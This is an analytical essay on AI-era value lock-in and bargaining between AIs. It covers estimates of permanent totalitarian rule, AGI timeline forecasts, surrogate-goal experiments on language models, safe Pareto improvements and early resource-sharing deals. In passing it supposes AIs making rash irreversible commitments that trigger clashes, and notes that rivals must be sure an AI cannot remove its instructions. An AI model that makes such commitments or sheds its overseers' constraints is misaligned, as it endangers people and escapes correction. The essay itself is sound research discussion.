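The few published probabilities that bear on the question mostly concern institutions. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. As 80,000 Hours quotes him, his estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease and rises to 25% if only one is left. Technology changes his estimate less. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the probability to 3% if parents could use it freely, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

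For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimated a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% covers governments that emerge at any time in ten centuries, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, so the two estimates roughly agree.

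Both are estimates for totalitarian governments, so they leave out good lock-in and lock-in that nobody planned. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. His figure is much larger than the other two partly because it covers every kind of lasting effect. 80,000 Hours says its figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the figure would be too low if everyone took comfort from it and stopped resisting.

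No one seems to have published a probability for bargaining lock-in. DiGiovanni models how commitments could clash but doesn't estimate how often they would. One reason may be that researchers are reluctant to share their work on threats widely, because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay.

The nearest figure comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which was sent to 135 researchers, 75 of whom responded. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability between five scenarios, including war, and "other". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. Someone who gave such a catastrophe a 10% chance and accepted the median for war would put the risk of this kind of war at about 1%.

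That isn't an estimate of bargaining lock-in, however. The war scenario covered catastrophes whose immediate cause was people's deliberate actions, so it leaves out a clash between AIs that nobody wanted. The survey doesn't show which kind of lock-in is more likely either. Its definition of catastrophe included a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential, so bad value lock-in could come under several of the scenarios. The researchers were also very unsure of their answers. They rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more.

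### What shorter timelines change

Many of these estimates date from when AGI seemed further away. MacAskill's August 2025 essay relied on forecasts from the website Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has since moved its forecast dates much earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only slight changes in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts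 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of AI causing so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. The group's forecast has changed so much in three months that it could change again, but it would be unreasonable to ignore it.

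Earlier AGI makes little difference to estimates that cover a whole century. If AGI were certain by 2100 instead of 90% likely, MacAskill's estimate would rise from a third to about 37%, assuming it rises in proportion. 80,000 Hours' estimate is more sensitive, because it assumes only a 25% chance that permanent rule will become technically possible. Raising that to 75% would triple the total to about 0.9%, and even certainty would raise it only to 1.25%. AGI also might not make permanent rule possible immediately, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that developing AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take further time.

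The speed of events after AGI could matter more for bargaining. Suppose serious disputes become ten times as frequent. If AIs also revise their policies ten times as often, the chance that a dispute comes before a revision stays the same. But if revision depends on people, who think no faster than before, that chance rises from two-thirds to 95% in the earlier example. So it matters a great deal whether AIs can correct their own bargaining policies or have to wait for human approval. The same speed-up makes it harder for values to last a million years, at least until society runs out of new technologies to invent.

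Shorter timelines don't clearly favour one power or several. MacAskill expects a rapid acceleration to leave one country or alliance far ahead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if US companies train such an AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft could keep China in the race and leave both countries with AIs that have similar flaws. Lifland and colleagues also think companies aren't on track to align such an AI. If they are right, values that become fixed soon are more likely to be bad, whichever country is ahead.

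## Whether the same precautions guard against both

The usual advice for preventing value lock-in is to put off irreversible choices until people understand them better. MacAskill lists ways to do this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), though he expects many of his ideas to be misguided. Governments could delay decisions about who owns resources in space, stop autocrats from using AI to entrench themselves, and slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Major new laws and institutions could expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

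MacAskill and Toby Ord have also promoted the period of moral inquiry that Hanson criticised, which a Forethought essay by MacAskill calls the "long reflection". *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the objection that making humanity safe would itself require large and irreversible decisions about space, global government and much else, so people would have to make some of the choices they wanted to reflect on before the reflection could start.

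### When waiting helps

Delaying an irreversible decision has value when its costs and benefits are uncertain, more information will arrive, and it is possible to wait. *Option value*, an introductory guide, takes these conditions from economics. Bargainers usually meet the first two, but whether they can wait without weakening their position depends partly on their rivals. If Alice waits while Bob commits to demanding 60%, she will know more when she chooses, but her best remaining option may be to accept 40%.

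A slowdown that applies to everyone avoids this problem. In the earlier example, two AIs that needed three days to verify each other's commitments had a 19% chance of committing too close together. If a slower intelligence explosion stretched the period in which they might commit from 30 days to 300, the chance would fall to 2%. Delaying claims to space would also postpone some of the disputes in which commitments could clash.

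Expiry dates make some commitments safer but weaken others. A rash demand that lapses after a year can't start a war ten years later. But a rival can wait out a temporary promise to retaliate, and a peace treaty that expires brings back the commitment problem.

Delay is least effective against bargaining habits that come from training. If developers put off deciding what their AI should treat as fair but keep training it, it may acquire a standard of fairness anyway.

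### Making a clash less costly

Bargainers could try to make clashes less harmful instead of preventing them. One way to do this is through a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and a strong bargainer doesn't have to give up its advantage.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from the local market. Bob could make the agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat would be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing. But the rival has no reason to prefer the new threat, so DiGiovanni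 suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested surrogate goals on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a method with three separate steps, in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might resist it more. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other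 behaviour.

This shows that developers can produce roughly the right responses, at least in short invented scenarios. The experiments used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The idea also works only if a rival believes that the agent has a surrogate goal, and the experiments didn't test whether a rival would.

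A second example is simulated conflict, in which two AIs bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and abide by the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a more general method, which replaces a game with a less harmful one that has the same incentives. They illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede on her own, because swerving is always better for her. But conceding leads to the highest total payoff, so the drivers can agree in advance that she will concede and that they will share the benefit.

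Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If only the first writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
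| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In both games, a driver does better by daring only if the other's chance of daring is below 1/6. The drivers therefore don't need to agree on who would have won the original game, because neither is worse off whatever they would have done in it.

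Not every game allows this. If the second driver can't concede, no outcome has a total above 6, and payments between the drivers aren't enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers could sell an outsider the right to collect 24 if both write "dare". If both did, they would actually swerve and pay the outsider the 24 they saved by not crashing. Both daring would leave them as badly off as before, except that they would keep the money from the sale. If each dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. Two AIs fighting over the whole world might struggle to find an outsider who trusts them to pay.

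Safe Pareto improvements do little to prevent value lock-in. They leave bargaining power unchanged, so a dictator with a strong position keeps it. If two AIs simulate a war over a successor's values instead of fighting it, they avoid the destruction, but the winner of the simulation still chooses the values.

### How early choices could rule these methods out

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda is mainly about keeping safe Pareto improvements available. It distinguishes two ways to lose them. In implementation lock-out, an AI can no longer adopt a safe Pareto improvement. In incentive lock-out, all the AIs could adopt one, but at least one AI has no incentive to.

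The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows how incentives could fail. Bob gets 0.4 if he looks at Alice's commitment first, and 0.6 if he commits blind and she hasn't done the same. A real war leaves both with nothing. Suppose they agree to simulate any war, with each having an equal chance of winning the whole resource, so that a clash is worth 0.5 to each. Bob should then always commit blind, since even a clash gets him more than 0.4. If Alice had expected to get 0.6 because Bob would look and concede, she now expects at most 0.5. She would do better to refuse the simulation, which leaves both of them exposed to a real war.

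To prevent this, each AI has to bargain as if the war would be real. DiGiovanni considers two versions of this condition. Under the first, an AI's demands must be the same as if its rival had refused to take part. Under the second, they must be the same as if the AI had known about the refusal before it set them. For example, suppose an AI expects its rival to take part and demands 60%, and would demand the same if the rival refused. If it would have demanded 50% had it known the rival would refuse, it meets the first version but fails the second. DiGiovanni isn't sure whether the second is necessary.

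If it is, the case for adopting surrogate goals before making other bargaining commitments is stronger. When a clash would make Bob lose both the resource and something equally valuable, he commits blind only if the chance of a clash is below 1/8. If he sets his demand knowing that his successor's surrogate goal will attract the threats, he would lose only the resource in a clash, so he accepts any chance below 1/3. If he adopts the surrogate goal first, the threatened loss matters to him as much as the old one did, and his limit stays at 1/8.

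AIs might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original dispute at lower stakes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes improvements more common but tends to make it harder to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent would want to take part in the same improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. The proof assumes that agents commit independently, can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and do not expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against them. DiGiovanni now wants to find out how many of these assumptions are necessary.

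A sensible precaution could cause implementation lock-out. For example, the ban on an AI changing its values without human approval could block a surrogate goal. Developers might be able to leave the AI's values alone instead of making an exception to the ban, since DiGiovanni points out that the AI only has to concede equally often to both kinds of threat. The three-step method does this with instructions around the model, so the ban might not rule it out. Rivals would still need to be sure that the AI couldn't remove the instructions.

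The Center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, misunderstand safe Pareto improvements, or are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and isn't sure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. Trying to correct the failures could backfire, for example by making AIs delay commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement.

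DiGiovanni concedes that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. This weakens the case for a large research programme more than the case for steps that take little effort and keep the option open. AIs might also adopt these improvements only after a serious conflict has begun.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who would gain

Torges argues for settling some bargaining questions early, because developers who can't tell which standard of fairness will favour them have less to argue about. They could agree to make their AIs compatible, for instance by using similar rewards or giving human trainers the same instructions on how an AI should bargain. Such an agreement would largely enforce itself, since a developer that broke it would make its own AI more likely to clash with others. Or the developers could build one AI together, so that they would not have separate AIs that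 needed to bargain.

Torges tends to think a joint AI would be better for the world, especially if the race is close. But it could be worse in terms of value lock-in. MacAskill also sees advantages in a single international project, but warns that it could create one extremely powerful entity and make autocracy more likely, so he wants power within any such project to be divided.

Forethought's 2026 essay on early deals relies on a different kind of ignorance, about who will end up stronger. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them. If 1 unit has a utility of 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1, then 10,000 units have a utility of 4. The gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An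 even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The two countries' gambles are together worth 200 guaranteed units, so a deal creates a surplus of 9,800. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90%, its gamble becomes worth about 3,980 guaranteed units and the surplus falls to about 6,020. At 99%, the surplus is about 880. The surplus shrinks whichever country pulls ahead, so neither can avoid this loss by hoping for favourable news. The leader would also reject an even split once its chance of winning exceeds about 92%.

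The leader may still prefer to hold out for better terms, but the weaker country can offer it a larger share now, and both can gain from not waiting. MacAskill's example is that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. With the same numbers and utilities, the stronger country would get 8,000 guaranteed units instead of a gamble it values at about 1,600, and the weaker country would get 2,000 instead of a gamble it values at about 6.

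The result depends heavily on the assumption about utility. If each country valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its half of the split, so neither country would have a reason to make a deal unless the contest itself might be destructive. Most governments probably care much more about avoiding ruin than about owning a second galaxy, but some AIs, and some people who want to do as much good as possible, might not. This is another reason to make such deals while people are still in charge of the negotiations.

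### Enforcement and rash agreement

A deal that looks good in advance may not survive once one side can take everything. No court can force a superpower to hand over half the universe, and sanctions won't deter a country that no longer needs anyone else. The essay suggests that the two countries could grow at matching rates and punish small violations before either could win outright. This would work only if each could see what the other was building, and it would fail if one could develop a decisive weapon in secret.

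AI-enforced treaties could help, but some versions would create the danger that bargaining research is meant to prevent. For example, two countries could each give an AI the power to retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. If the AIs had different ideas of what counted as a violation, the deal could cause a war. The essay leaves open whether a resource-sharing deal could be enforced, but is more optimistic than pessimistic.

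People might also agree to something they don't understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. To prevent something similar in space, governments could let people trade away no more than, say, 10% of their future claims to resources there. They could also let courts or trusted AIs cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

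Countries could limit a deal to resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate the rest later. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if one country is much stronger when talks resume, it will get better terms, so each country has a reason to race for that position as the date approaches.

### What to fix early and what to leave open

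Waiting conflicts less with committing early if the two apply to different decisions. In DiGiovanni's model of bargaining, an AI can hand its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal while leaving its actual demands open. Two countries could also agree on how to divide resources without deciding what to do with them. This suggests fixing the rules that everyone would accept before knowing who gains from them, and leaving demands and values open for as long as possible. This advice is an inference from the two lines of work, and it doesn't resolve every case.

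Dividing resources also affects whose values survive. A permanent even split between two governments would guarantee half of everything to whoever controls each one. If one is a dictatorship, the deal protects the dictator from foreign rivals, but it might also stop the dictator from ruling the whole world. The essay on early deals favours power-sharing partly because two systems allow comparison and trade between different moral views. This argument is strongest when the alternative is a race that either side could win, and weaker when a better-governed country is far ahead and willing to share power more widely.

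Developers could also commit to a safer procedure too early and choose a bad one, because researchers don't yet know which conditions such a procedure must meet. But if developers wait for a complete theory, AIs may already have set their demands by then. Developers could instead start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as teaching models about surrogate goals and checking that new safety rules don't forbid such goals.

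### Urgency and the case for more general work

Different groups have made the most detailed case for each kind of work. The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on preventing conflict between AIs, while Forethought has done more on values, institutions and the distribution of power. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting how values, institutions and the distribution of power become locked in, as well as by preventing extinction. Both groups are interested in power-sharing deals.

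Work on bargaining seems more neglected. Oesterheld and colleagues published their experiments on surrogate goals in April 2026, two years after training the models. Many people already work on preventing autocracy, though MacAskill thinks they often overlook how advanced AI could make it worse. Some precautions against value lock-in are neglected too. MacAskill says proposals for governing a rapid expansion into space get little serious discussion, presumably because the relevant experts think such an expansion is very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

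Work on AI bargaining is neglected, but most of the theory can wait if AIs will probably find safer ways to bargain by themselves. The urgent part is to avoid blocking those methods in the meantime. Work on international agreements to prevent value lock-in may need to start earlier, because governments take years to negotiate and AIs can't do all of that for them. Shorter timelines make both kinds of work more urgent, but a treaty is less likely to be finished in time than a change that a single AI company can make.

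Some people would rather put the effort into general alignment and governance, which could reduce both dangers. A slower intelligence explosion would give people more time to correct bad values and rash demands. Better control over what AIs learn could prevent both spite and disloyalty. An aligned AI could also ask its overseers before making a dangerous commitment, and overseers who knew about surrogate goals could tell it about them.

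This is a good reason to put most of the resources into general work, but that work wouldn't cover everything. Two AIs can each do what their developers want and still fail to agree, and a company that tests only its own AI would miss this. Torges suggests that companies could let their AIs interact before release, or that regulators could require each new AI to be tested against existing ones. Later developers would then have to adapt to whichever AI came first, which would give every company another reason to rush.
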